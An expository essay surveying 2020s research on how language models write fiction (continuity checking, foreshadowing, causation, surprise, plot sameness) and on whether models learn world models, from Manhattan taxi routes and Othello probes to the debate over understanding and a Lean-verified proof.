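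A list also preserves mistakes. In one horror story, Bishop Armitage orders an exorcism in the opening chapter, and four chapters later the model calls him Bishop Haldane. NSTAgent recorded the new name, and every later chapter that mentions him uses it. Nothing in the system compares a new entry with the earlier text unless the model searches that text, which Luna hardly ever did.

### Checking each scene before the next

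ConWriter, which Li, Yang and colleagues released in August 2026, adds such a check. Ruth's story can serve as an example of how it writes a scene:

1. It keeps a fixed record of the premise, the characters' traits, the rules of the world and the style, and a changing record of events, relationships, times and unfinished business. The second record would now include the locked shed and the key in the lake.
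2. Before writing the next morning's scene, it works out what must already be true (the bicycle is out of reach), what must be true afterwards (the brother is at work) and what must not happen (somebody opens the shed with the lost key).
3. The model drafts the scene with these conditions in its prompt.
4. The program checks the draft against the conditions and both records. It looks harder at scenes where the model's probabilities, or a rough substitute based on the wording, suggest uncertainty.
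5. If something conflicts, the model rewrites only the sentences at fault, and the program checks the scene again.
6. Only a scene that passes can change the record. The program discards a scene that keeps failing.

The conditions make sure that a scene is possible, but giving a character a reason to act is a further step.

The researchers tested ConWriter on 20 of the ConStory-Bench requests, with minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. These are the average error densities for three models, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-nano:

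| Minimum length | Without ConWriter | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 6,000 words | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 12,000 words | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

Some of the reported reductions rest on very few errors. With Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, the error density fell from 0.166 to 0.035, which the paper reports as a 79 per cent improvement. The scores and word counts imply that each figure comes from a single detected error in 20 stories. The density was lower with ConWriter because the story containing the error had run to about 14,000 words, compared with about 3,000 without ConWriter.

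The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash are more convincing. At 12,000 words, its scores work out to about 16 detected errors across 20 stories without ConWriter and about eight with it, in stories of similar length. ConWriter has an advantage in this test because it checks for the same five categories of error that the benchmark measures. A panel of readers, or a judge with a different list, might see less improvement.

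When the researchers switched off parts of the system, again with DeepSeek at 3,000 words, the density rose from 0.13 to 0.75 without the changing record, to 0.68 without the checks and to 0.55 without the measure of uncertainty. There were too few stories to rank the three parts with confidence. But on the continuation requests, the version without the changing record did better than the full system.

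Because of all this checking, ConWriter used three to thirteen times as many tokens per story as the same model writing without it, in a comparison on five requests. It also worked badly with GPT-5, the strongest model tested. GPT-5 could finish its stories at 3,000 words, where the detected errors fell from two to one. At 6,000 and 12,000 words, it sometimes failed to fix the sentences that the program had flagged, or fixed them but missed the required length, and the researchers had no usable results to report.

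## Whether events in generated fiction happen for a reason

Like the story in which Paul suddenly gives away his bakery, a story can be free of contradictions and still lack reasons for its events. A shared theme can make the gap harder to notice, as in this invented example:

> Ines repaired clocks in a shop beside the station. On Monday the church clock stopped at noon. On Tuesday a stranger left a silver watch on her counter. On Wednesday she wrote to the sister she had not spoken to for twelve years. That night every clock in the shop struck at once.

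Everything here suits a story about lost time, but the events don't cause one another. As far as a reader can tell, the stranger would have left the watch even if the church clock had kept going, and Ines would have written to her sister without the watch. The sentences are linked by theme, much as the shells in Coral's story were linked to her name. Adding "Inside the lid she found a pawn ticket in her sister's name" would give Ines a reason to write, because she would learn that her sister is short of money.

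Researchers have looked for this weakness by testing whether models use what a story sets up, and by comparing models' plots with human-written ones. The models' plots are better connected than Ines's week but have few surprises.

### Chekhov's pistol and Sir Henry's boot

Anton Chekhov advised that a pistol hanging on the wall in the first act should go off in the next. In *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation*, Yun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models follow this advice. They divide each setup and its resolution into three parts, which *The Hound of the Baskervilles* illustrates:

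- **Foreshadow:** one of Sir Henry's boots disappears from his hotel, and nobody can explain it.
- **Trigger:** the investigation reveals that there is a hound, and that the villain, Stapleton, needs something with Sir Henry's scent on it.
- **Payoff:** the reader learns that Stapleton stole the boot to train the hound to hunt Sir Henry.

The trigger determines when the story should explain the boot. Explaining it earlier would spoil the suspense, and never explaining it would leave that part of the plot unresolved.

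To collect examples, the researchers had GPT-4.1 search book summaries for sentence pairs that might be a setup and its payoff. Other models then rejected pairs that shared only a theme, were too close together or had a setup that needed no explanation. This left 629 pairs from 148 books. Half of the payoffs came within 13 sentences of the setup, and a tenth came more than 45 sentences later. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one accepted 89 and the other 96.

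The researchers' program keeps a list of setups that still lack a payoff. Before each new scene, it checks which triggers have occurred and adds the matching payoffs to the writing prompt as requirements. After the scene, it crosses off the setups that the scene resolved and adds any new ones.

In one test, they cut each summary just before the payoff and asked a model for the next sentence. A judge, also a language model, gave 1 if the sentence implied the original payoff, 0 if it contradicted it and 0.5 if it did neither. These are the average scores:

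| Model | Ordinary prompt | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.569 | 0.911 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.657 | 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.481 | 0.781 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.517 | 0.797 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.583 | 0.898 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.530 | 0.802 |

The program had put the payoff into the prompt, so the much higher scores in the last column mainly show that models can write an ending they are given. The scores for ordinary prompts don't prove that models forgot the boot. If an embarrassed porter brought it back after cleaning it, the boot would have a good payoff, but the judge would compare the porter with Stapleton and mark the sentence down.

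In a harder and more informative test, the model read a summary one sentence at a time and decided after each whether the payoff was due. When the prompt described the open setups in plain language, GPT-4.1-mini came within three sentences of the right place in 58.0 per cent of cases. Of its mistakes, 235 were early and 17 were late. Yun and colleagues report that models often reacted when a relevant character or keyword came up again, before the conditions for the payoff existed. The models seem to have used association in place of a reason, since mentioning boots a second time does not explain the theft.

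With explicit triggers, GPT-4.1-mini got 69.8 per cent right and made 166 early mistakes. Some of this gain may come from the extra information, because a trigger describes what to wait for. Qwen2.5 3B answered too early in 601 of the 629 cases without triggers and in 550 with them.

Yun and colleagues also argue that models can recognise a payoff but not write it, because GPT-4.1-mini scored only 0.453 for its continuations in this test. But none of their reported continuation scores is higher than the matching detection rate, which suggests that they counted every missed payoff as a failed continuation. If so, GPT-4.1-mini's main difficulty was finding the right moment, since it wrote a suitable continuation in about 78 per cent of the cases where it had found that moment (0.453 divided by 0.580), and in 93 per cent with the program.

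Full novels would probably be harder than summaries, because a novel mentions hundreds of objects that don't matter to the plot, while a summary mentions a missing boot only because it matters. Wan and Chen's story-writing system listed the story's open questions for GPT-5.6 Luna in every chapter but didn't supply the answers. The resulting stories abandoned about as many plot elements as those written with a running summary. Inventing a good payoff may therefore be harder for a model than keeping track of which questions need one.

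### The same premise, six times over

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared whole stories on a much larger scale. It took 10,272 published short stories and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to derive a writing prompt from each. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote their own stories from these prompts. Including the originals, the dataset had 61,608 stories averaging about 4,750 words.

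To find differences in plot rather than wording, GPT-5.1 turned 600 of the stories into structured notes on elements such as characters, events and time. It compared the notes for the six versions of each premise and proposed questions with fixed answers, such as how often the story jumps in time. The researchers removed duplicates, leaving 304 questions, which Gemini 3 Flash answered for every story. Two people answered a sample of 240 and agreed with Gemini slightly more than with each other.

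A simple classifier could then tell human stories from generated ones with an F1 score of 93.2 per cent, without using any of the questions about style. These are some of the answers that differed most consistently:

| Feature | Human authors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity of the main causal chain (1 to 5) | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| How far a surprise changes the meaning of earlier scenes (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 2.95 |
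| Jumps in time (1 to 5) | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| The protagonist's choice decides the outcome | 46% | 69% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The story ends in inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| The protagonist's choices are morally ambiguous | 59% | 38% |

In the first row, Gemini rated the generated stories as more tightly linked than the human ones, and the protagonist's own decisions settled the outcome more often. This counts against the view that models string events together without causes. The second row suggests a different fault, because unexpected events in the generated stories did less to change how a reader sees the earlier scenes.

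The causal rating measures how continuous a single causal chain is from the incident that starts the story to the ending, not whether each event has a good reason. A human-written story with two subplots and a flashback could lose points even if every event in it had a good cause. The rating also can't distinguish a convincing motive from a merely stated one.

The design may have exaggerated some of the differences. The prompts included each original's "thematic direction", which would encourage a model to spell out the theme. Three of the five models also averaged about 3,000 words, roughly half as many as the human writers, and a shorter story has less room for subplots. The classifier did just as well on human and generated stories of matching length, so length can't explain its success, but the averages in the table aren't adjusted for length.

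A smaller comparison seems to rank people and models the other way round, but it doesn't contradict the ratings in StoryScope because its coherence score is weak evidence about whether events happen for a reason. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lappin and his colleagues compared 60 human stories based on film images with stories by five models about the same images. The human stories scored 0.50 for coherence, and the best models 0.45. The score combines measures such as how long characters stay in the story, how smoothly the topic changes and how well the text keeps referring to the same people. One component counts the variety of unstated relations between sentences, which could include causes, but it doesn't measure whether those causes are good ones. Ines's story would probably get a respectable score, partly because she appears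 throughout it.

### Battles, golden fingers and eleven labels

The five models in StoryScope also wrote plots that resembled one another. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such sameness, based on Chinese web fiction. It argues that models reproduce familiar plot patterns because they don't understand what each step is for.

Ma and colleagues began with the work of the Russian scholar Vladimir Propp, who in 1928 reduced folk tales to 31 "functions", such as a prohibition and its violation. They adapted these into 34 functions for web novels. In one, the hero acquires a "golden finger", the genre's name for an extraordinary power or advantage.

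To test understanding, researchers asked ten models to label the functions in two short passages. The best models, Qwen3 32B and Doubao, scored 0.364, or four of the eleven labels, and the worst scored 0.091, or one label. Some of the expected answers are also doubtful. For example, when a masked man appears and his face can't be made out, the answer key labels this as exposing an enemy's identity or deception. A model marked wrong for choosing another label may have understood the scene better than one marked right.

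Three models each continued the same opening five times. Doubao's plots followed only two sequences of functions, which differed in a single step. DeepSeek-R1's plots followed five different sequences, though most of them ended in victory or defeat. Doubao was better than DeepSeek at labelling, with an F1 score of 0.533 against 0.276. This is the opposite of what we would expect if poor understanding caused the repetition, though three models are too few to establish any relationship.

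No human authors continued the opening, so there is no way to know how much variety to expect from it. The human web novels also followed patterns. Each of the six that Ma and colleagues identified, such as a difficult task followed by its completion, appeared in at least 60 per cent of the human scenes they sampled for it. Authors who follow a convention usually know what it is for. One model repeated itself a great deal, but the data don't show why.

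### Surprising, then inevitable

In *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, the literary scholar Katherine Elkins (2026) argues that models have difficulty with what she calls narrative causation. An event in fiction must surprise readers when it happens and seem inevitable when they look back. This differs from physical causation, since a ball's fall has a cause but doesn't surprise anyone.

Her main example is *Pride and Prejudice*. Elizabeth and Darcy start out disliking each other, and Darcy's letter shocks her. But Jane Austen has already shown Wickham being evasive and Darcy behaving consistently, so the truth in the letter fits what came before. Readers of a romance expect the couple to end up together, but they shouldn't be able to see how two such people could.

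A mystery plot depends on details whose importance changes. The murderer may first appear as a guest at a dinner party, in a scene that seems to be about the food. After the revelation, readers see the same scene as evidence of motive or opportunity. Mystery writers deliberately play down important details, but most other writing repeats or emphasises what matters, so a model can learn to treat prominence as a sign of importance.

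Elkins thinks that writing forwards, one token at a time, makes such effects hard to achieve. When the model reaches the revelation, the dinner party is already written, and ordinary generation can't go back to add the clue. The model also doesn't draft several complete plots and keep the one that works best in hindsight. She accepts that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose rhymes in advance, but points out that it planned only a line or two of verse ahead.

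A higher temperature wouldn't solve the problem, because it makes the words less predictable without making the events any more surprising in a useful way. "The cat sat on the dragon" is unexpected, but nothing earlier in the story has prepared for it. In Lappin's comparison, human stories had a perplexity of 13.6 when measured with one model, while the models' stories scored between 3.1 and 4.3. This confirms that people choose less predictable words, but it doesn't show that they write better twists.

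Writing a story in order, without revising earlier text, seems to make it harder to give events a reason, but not impossible. A writer can decide late in a story which earlier details to use. If a boot went missing in chapter two for no reason, the writer can explain it in chapter twelve by inventing a hound that needed it. This requires looking back over the text, which attention heads allow a model to do. Dickens published his novels in instalments and couldn't change a chapter once it was sold, but he could plan later chapters and rethink them before each deadline.

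### Playing fair with the reader

Detective stories make Elkins's double requirement easier to measure, because the question of who did it has a definite answer. In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2025) describe a story as playing fair when its clues would lead a careful reader to the culprit while a careless one goes astray. Their measure of how uninformed a reader is at a given point is

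H = −Σ p\*(y) log p(y),

where the sum runs over the suspects, p(y) is the probability the reader gives to suspect y, and p\*(y) is the probability given by an ideal reader who knows everything about how such stories turn out.

Suppose there are four suspects and the ideal reader is already certain who is guilty. A reader with no idea gives each suspect 25 per cent, so H is 2 bits (using base-2 logarithms). A reader misled by the false clues might give the murderer 5 per cent, which raises H to 4.3 bits. This reader is worse off than one who knows nothing, and the ending will greatly surprise them. A careful reader who gives the murderer 60 per cent has an H of only 0.7 bits.

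Surprise and coherence work against each other under any one interpretation of a story, because the same event can't be both unexpected and expected. A good mystery achieves both by changing how the reader interprets the evidence. In Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, the narrator is the murderer, and his account contains the clues. Most readers trust him until the end, and only then see why he mentioned that somebody had moved a chair.

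Wagner and colleagues used language models as simulated readers to score generated and published stories. Many models could write a surprising mystery or a coherent one, but even strong models had trouble writing one that was both. Human readers rated the published stories substantially higher for fairness, coherence and enjoyment, and their ratings correlated with the automatic scores. Christie's stories also scored as more surprising and fairer than Conan Doyle's, which fits her reputation for twists.

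Most human writers would also fall short of Christie and Conan Doyle. Still, the result agrees with StoryScope, which found that generated stories had continuous causal chains but fewer surprises that changed the meaning of earlier scenes. Both studies support Elkins's description of what is missing, but they don't test her explanation, because they don't compare a model that writes straight through with the same model when it can go back.

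Wagner and colleagues point out that if a model keeps writing much the same mystery, an experienced reader can name the culprit without using the clues. For example, a reader who has seen the friendly doctor turn out to be guilty in the last ten stories will suspect him first in the next one.

### Planning, rewriting and asking differently

The obvious reply to Elkins is that a model doesn't have to write a story in a single pass. If it works from an outline, the ending is in the prompt before it writes the dinner party, so it can seat the murderer at the table. If it revises, it can finish the story and then add a clue to the first chapter. With either method, the model may hint too heavily at the ending because the ending is already in its context. A separate reader, human or simulated, could catch this by trying to guess the ending from the early chapters.

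Elkins largely accepts this reply. The most successful process her group has found involves repeated rounds of planning, evaluation and revision with a person taking part. She also reports, from preliminary work on complete AI-generated novels, that the same model wrote markedly different fiction depending on the prompt, the workflow and the way her group accessed it. She writes that a statement about what a model "cannot do" may really be about how somebody asked. She hasn't yet published the details, so it isn't clear how much closer the better workflows came to matching human novels.

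Revision has to change the plot to make a difference. Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and similar faults. Their classifier, which ignores style, still separated these stories from human ones with an F1 score of 93.9 per cent, compared with 95.5 before the rewriting. The rewriting had left the events much the same. An editor who wanted Ines to have a reason for her letter would need to add the pawn ticket to the story.

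### Training for agreeable stories

Weak motives might also come from the later stages of training. Characters usually act because they want something and someone or something stands in their way. If developers reward a model for harmless, pleasant answers, it may learn to avoid the quarrels and bad intentions that give characters something to do. Elkins offers this as a hypothesis and also suggests that instruction tuning may reward models for following a request literally rather than exploring it.

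Some features of generated stories fit the idea that training models to be agreeable may make their fiction more positive. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that models' science fiction leaned towards positive relationships and lacked the dramatic dynamics of human stories. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) found that generated characters are more likely than human-written ones to change during a story, for example from sadness to joy. But agreeable training doesn't make every model's stories cheerful. In StoryScope, the rating model classed the settings of 88 per cent of Gemini's stories as bleak and oppressive.

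These comparisons involve finished models, so they can't show which stage of training is responsible. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of models with 7 billion weights, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through successive stages. Every version wrote very short stories, and the researchers used a base model from the other family to measure how surprising the words were. After instruction tuning, surprise per token had fallen by 9.2 per cent for OLMo-2 and 24.9 per cent for Zephyr. After the next stage, in which the models learned from preferred and rejected answers, the figures were 7.0 and 24.0 per cent.

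By this measure, nearly all the change came from imitating example answers, before any training on preferences. This is some evidence against the idea that rewards for agreeable text are the main cause. However, when measured with each family's own final model, the stories became still more familiar after preference training, so that stage had some effect. The stories were at most 220 tokens long and the measurements concern words, so we can't tell from them whether a character in a longer story would have had better reasons before the training.

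### Generic prompts

Many of the best-known findings about repetitive plots come from simple requests. Elkins describes a study by Rettberg and Wigers, who collected 11,800 stories from GPT-4o-mini by repeating one basic prompt and changing the country. In the overwhelming majority, someone lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events. A person given the same request thousands of times might also fall back on a formula.

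In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, Wilkens (2026) measured how much the prompt matters. GPT-5 wrote opening chapters from a request of one sentence, or from detailed instructions that asked it to plan first and gave it the biography of an imaginary author. Wilkens converted each text into an embedding and calculated the average similarity between pairs, where 1 would mean that they were identical. For prize-nominated literary fiction, the results were:

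| Texts | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic prompt | 0.682 |
| Human novels | 0.635 |
| GPT-5, detailed prompt | 0.580 |

The detailed prompts made GPT-5's chapters more varied than the human novels. The comparison between the two kinds of prompt is more reliable than the comparison with human novels, because Wilkens averaged each human novel's embeddings over all its parts, and averaging tends to make books look more alike.

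Much of the variety came from outside the model. GPT-5 responded well to 233 different imaginary authors, but the chapters it wrote from the same biography tended to be alike. Their average similarity was 0.71, higher even than with the basic prompt. The measure also covers subject and style together, so a varied set of chapters could still share a plot. Still, the results show that a generic prompt is a poor guide to the range of fiction a model can produce. Wilkens didn't test whether better prompts also give characters better reasons to act.

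### No automatic test for a good reason

A program can reliably check millions of a model's mathematical answers and proofs, so developers can train the model by rewarding the correct ones. Nobody has a program that can check whether a character's reason for leaving her husband is convincing, so feedback on motives has to come from readers or another model's opinion.

Other models can be very unreliable judges. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked their trained models which of two texts was "more creative", one version of Zephyr preferred a story's words in random order to the story itself 87 per cent of the time. All the models passed this test when asked which text was "better", but a model that can tell a scrambled story is worse than an intact one may still not notice that Ines had no reason to write her letter. Later training did little to increase the models' preference for predictable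 stories, so judges of this kind may not be what makes plots so alike.

People don't always agree on these judgments either. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), human raters assessed passages that models had written to fill gaps in stories. Their agreement was 0.717 for coherence but only 0.490 for consistency with the whole narrative, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reward based on judgments like these would be noisy, especially for qualities that depend on the entire story.

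Sales can't replace such a test. Many AI-drafted novels are now on sale, and Russell and colleagues report that a detector flagged nearly 20 per cent of a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon as largely AI-generated. But people usually buy a novel before reading it, and they may enjoy its mood or setting without caring much why things happen.

The measure of fair play comes closest to an automatic test, since it checks whether the clues would lead a careful reader to the answer. It works because a detective story has a short list of suspects, one of whom is guilty. For most events in fiction, readers want to know why somebody acted, and there is no short list of possible reasons. Ines could have written to her sister because of a pawn ticket, a funeral or a dream, and a program would have to judge how well each fits everything else in the story about her.

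## Predicting well with a wrong map, and the dispute over understanding

Directions through a city make a good test of whether a model that predicts well has also learned what the text describes, because we can look up which streets meet, but not why Ines wrote to her sister. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. The models gave nearly perfect directions, yet the street map those directions implied was badly wrong.

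### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The researchers started from records of real taxi rides and a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "East" and "North". The models never saw the map and learned only to predict the next token. Each model was trained on one of three kinds of route: the shortest route, the shortest route after random changes to the length of each street (to imitate traffic), or a random walk.

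All three models did very well on the usual tests. The next turn they predicted as most likely was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. A probe could identify which intersection the route had reached from a model's internal activity in 91 to 99 per cent of cases.

But a legal next move is weak evidence. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two very different boards can also allow the same next move, and the difference between them may not affect which moves are legal until many moves later.

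Their two metrics therefore cover turns further ahead. Both depend on which sequences of turns a model accepts after a given route. A model accepts a sequence if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1 per cent.

- **Compression:** two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, perhaps one by going east then north and the other by going north then east. Whatever is legal after one is legal after the other, so the model should accept the same continuations.
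- **Distinction:** two routes end in different places, so some sequences of turns are legal after one and illegal after the other. Recall is the share of these real differences that the model makes. Precision is the share of the differences it makes that are real.

Suppose ten sequences are legal from one corner but not from another. If a model correctly identifies two of the ten, but also wrongly treats three other sequences as distinguishing the corners, its recall is 2/10, or 20 per cent, and its precision is 2/5, or 40 per cent.

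The researchers also tested detours. While a model gave directions, they replaced some of its turns with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The last four columns show the percentage of valid trips when the chance of a detour at each turn was 0, 1, 10 or 75 per cent:

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% |
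|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10 | 35 | 20 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, varied | 5 | 37 | 24 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 50 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

A single detour was apparently enough to ruin nearly every trip that had one. The shortest routes averaged about 41 tokens in training, so if the test trips were similar, a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn would have affected only about a third of them, which is little more than the fall from 99 to 69.

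But a shortest route never contains a wrong turn, so the first two models had no examples of recovering from one. The metrics also penalise them for rejecting legal turns that no shortest route would take. Neither objection applies to the model trained on random walks, which had seen every sort of turn and still treated equivalent routes differently half the time. The map the researchers drew from 6,400 of its trips contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They then added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so random errors alone don't explain the model's mistakes.

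Yet this model also handled detours best. The study therefore shows that a model can navigate well with an incoherent map, but it gives less direct evidence that the bad map causes the failures. Compression is also a strict test, because one disagreement fails the whole pair. A turn with a probability of 1.1 per cent after one route and 0.9 per cent after the other would count as a disagreement.

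The same weakness appeared in general-purpose language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about who sits in which of three seats when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it accepted the same further clues for both only 21 per cent of the time.

### A board inside the model

A well-known experiment with the board game Othello seems to suggest the opposite. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each new disc flips any opposing discs caught in a line between it and another disc of the same colour. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, so the legal moves depend on the colours of discs all over the board.

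In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in a board game from lists of earlier moves. The model never saw a board or the rules, and each move was only a token. A probe could still read the state of the whole board from the model's internal activity.

That alone would not show that the model used the board, so the researchers changed it:

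1. They gave the model a list of moves and read the board from its activity part of the way through the layers.
2. They altered the activity so that the probe read one square differently, for example with a black disc in place of a white one.
3. They let the remaining layers run and looked at which moves the model predicted.

The predicted moves were legal for the edited board rather than the real one. Since the list of moves was the same and only the internal board had changed, this is causal evidence that the model used the board to predict moves, and that the board was not just an unused by-product.

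One doubt remained. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the probes in the first study were nonlinear, so a probe might have worked out the board itself from simpler information. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed the doubt. A simple linear probe was enough once the researchers labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. The edit then becomes a single addition:

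new activity = old activity + γ × w,

where w is the probe's direction for the new state of the square and γ sets the strength of the change. *MetaOthello* (2026) used the same method, with γ = 5, on models trained on more than one version of the rules. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the layout of the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

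### Random games and championship games

Vafa and colleagues resolved much of the apparent conflict by running their two metrics on the original Othello models. The model trained on randomly generated games did well on both metrics, while the one trained on championship games did badly on both, although the two had scored about equally on the older tests. When the researchers forced detours on them, the first model still played nearly perfect games and the second failed immediately.

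The taxi models differed in the same way, probably because strong players' moves and shortest routes follow patterns, and a model can predict much of them from those patterns alone. In a random game, any legal move may come next, so the surest way to predict it is to keep track of the board. The results for the invented country of Andoria were similar, in that models learned a usable fact only from text they could not predict from the pairing of two names.

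Even a board that a model uses may be incomplete. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave trained models small new tasks that depended on the position in an Othello game. A model that had learned the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position, and usually different answers for different positions. On these two measures, where 1 is perfect, a transformer with Othello training scored 0.703 and 0.624, while one without it scored 0.708 and 0.843.

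When the researchers fine-tuned models to write out the board, the models often got some discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. The models had recovered "enough of" the board to predict the next move. This is compatible with the editing experiment, which shows that the model uses its board for the task it learned, but not that the board is complete or that the model will use it for anything else.

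The same paper has a more striking case from physics. A transformer learned to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best fitted the model's answers. For one group of solar systems it found F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance altogether, and it found a different formula for each of five groups. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly led to the correct law every time.

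Part of this failure may have been unavoidable. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a list of positions contains very little information about it. That wouldn't explain why the distance was missing. Kepler, whom the paper uses as its comparison, also predicted orbits without knowing the law of gravity, and few people would say that he understood nothing about planets.

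### An octopus on the telegraph line

Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether any of this amounts to understanding. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They defined form as the marks or sounds of language, and meaning as the link between those forms and what a speaker wants to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.

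In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and then starts answering in place of one islander. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply plausibly with praise. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks what she can make with a few sticks to defend herself. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick and can't work out what to suggest.

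A present-day chatbot could give plenty of advice about the bear, but its training text includes such advice, while the octopus had only two people's chat, so the chatbot's success doesn't refute the argument. The Othello experiments are a better reply, because the model received only form and built something that works like a board, which shows that form can reveal the structure that produced it. Bender and Koller could answer that the model still lacks any link between its tokens and discs on a table. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the convention that maps each token to a square as a separate part of its account, and in these experiments the researchers supplied that convention.

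Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the premise that meaning needs such a link. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), they argue that much of a concept's meaning is how it relates to other concepts. People know what a dragon is, for example, although nobody has pointed at one. On this view, researchers can't tell whether a model has meanings from its training data and training task, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

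Their position fits the Othello result well, since the probe found a set of relations between squares. But it also sets a standard that models can fail. If the meaning of an intersection is its place among other intersections, the taxi models captured only part of that meaning, because an intersection's role in them changed with the route that led there. Likewise, the role of "koala" in GPT-4o wrongly included a connection to people's dinners.

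Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (first released in 2023), distinguish two skills. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is using language in the world, which requires reasoning, general knowledge, social understanding and keeping track of a situation. They cite evidence from neuroscience that some people who have lost most of their language to brain damage can still do arithmetic or play chess. They judged the models of the time to be strong in formal competence but patchy in functional competence.

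One would expect that combination to produce smooth stories with missing motives. But the division between the two skills is based on human brains, and next-word prediction trains a model on both through the same loss. Models answered some causal questions wrongly even though a probe could read the right answer, which suggests that some of the missing competence is present but unused. Mahowald and colleagues also expected that extra training or outside tools could supply functional skills, so later progress in reasoning doesn't contradict them.

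Some of the disagreement is about words. *Whether LLMs “understand” anything is mostly a terminological dispute* points out that people mean several different things when they say a model understands, and that experiments could in principle settle most of these claims once people specify which one they mean. If understanding means being able to use a connection under negation, in reverse and in changed circumstances, it doesn't matter whether the model has ever seen a stick.

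### Patches that never join up

A LessWrong post from November 2025, *Insofar As I Think LLMs “Don’t Really Understand Things”*, describes the suspected fault without relying on a theory of meaning. Its author imagines someone photographing small parts of a world map and putting the pictures in a bag. A person would assemble them into one map. In the author's sceptical moments, a language model seems to leave them loose in the bag. It can chain together three or four pictures, but it would never notice that two distant pieces can't belong to the same map.

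A second image shows a crystal. The model builds separate patches that are each consistent, and when two patches meet and don't fit, it carries on without rearranging them. The author had seen this in mathematical proofs, where models defined a symbol one way and later used it to mean something else. The same sort of error occurs when a bishop's name changes four chapters into a horror story.

The best reply, which several commenters made, is that people do this too. One remembered someone who advised building a certain thing in a video game "as soon as possible", then posted a list of priorities with that thing near the bottom. Another noted that students and professional mathematicians also change the meaning of a term halfway through a proof. The author conceded that larger models stay consistent over larger patches, but suspected that people can notice and repair a conflict without a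 bigger brain.

A commenter proposed giving the model a permanent list of definitions and having it check each answer against the list. Story systems that keep such records contradict themselves less, but not by enough to settle the dispute over understanding. Formal mathematics applies the same idea far more strictly.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a simple estimate. The proof is written in the programming language Lean, where a program called a kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a passage that merely resembles a proof will fail.

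The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof. Volunteers confirmed that the 17 million lines compile, used two independent tools to check that the theorem proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis, and ran the proof through several separately written checkers. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a further check of all 175,187 files found no errors.

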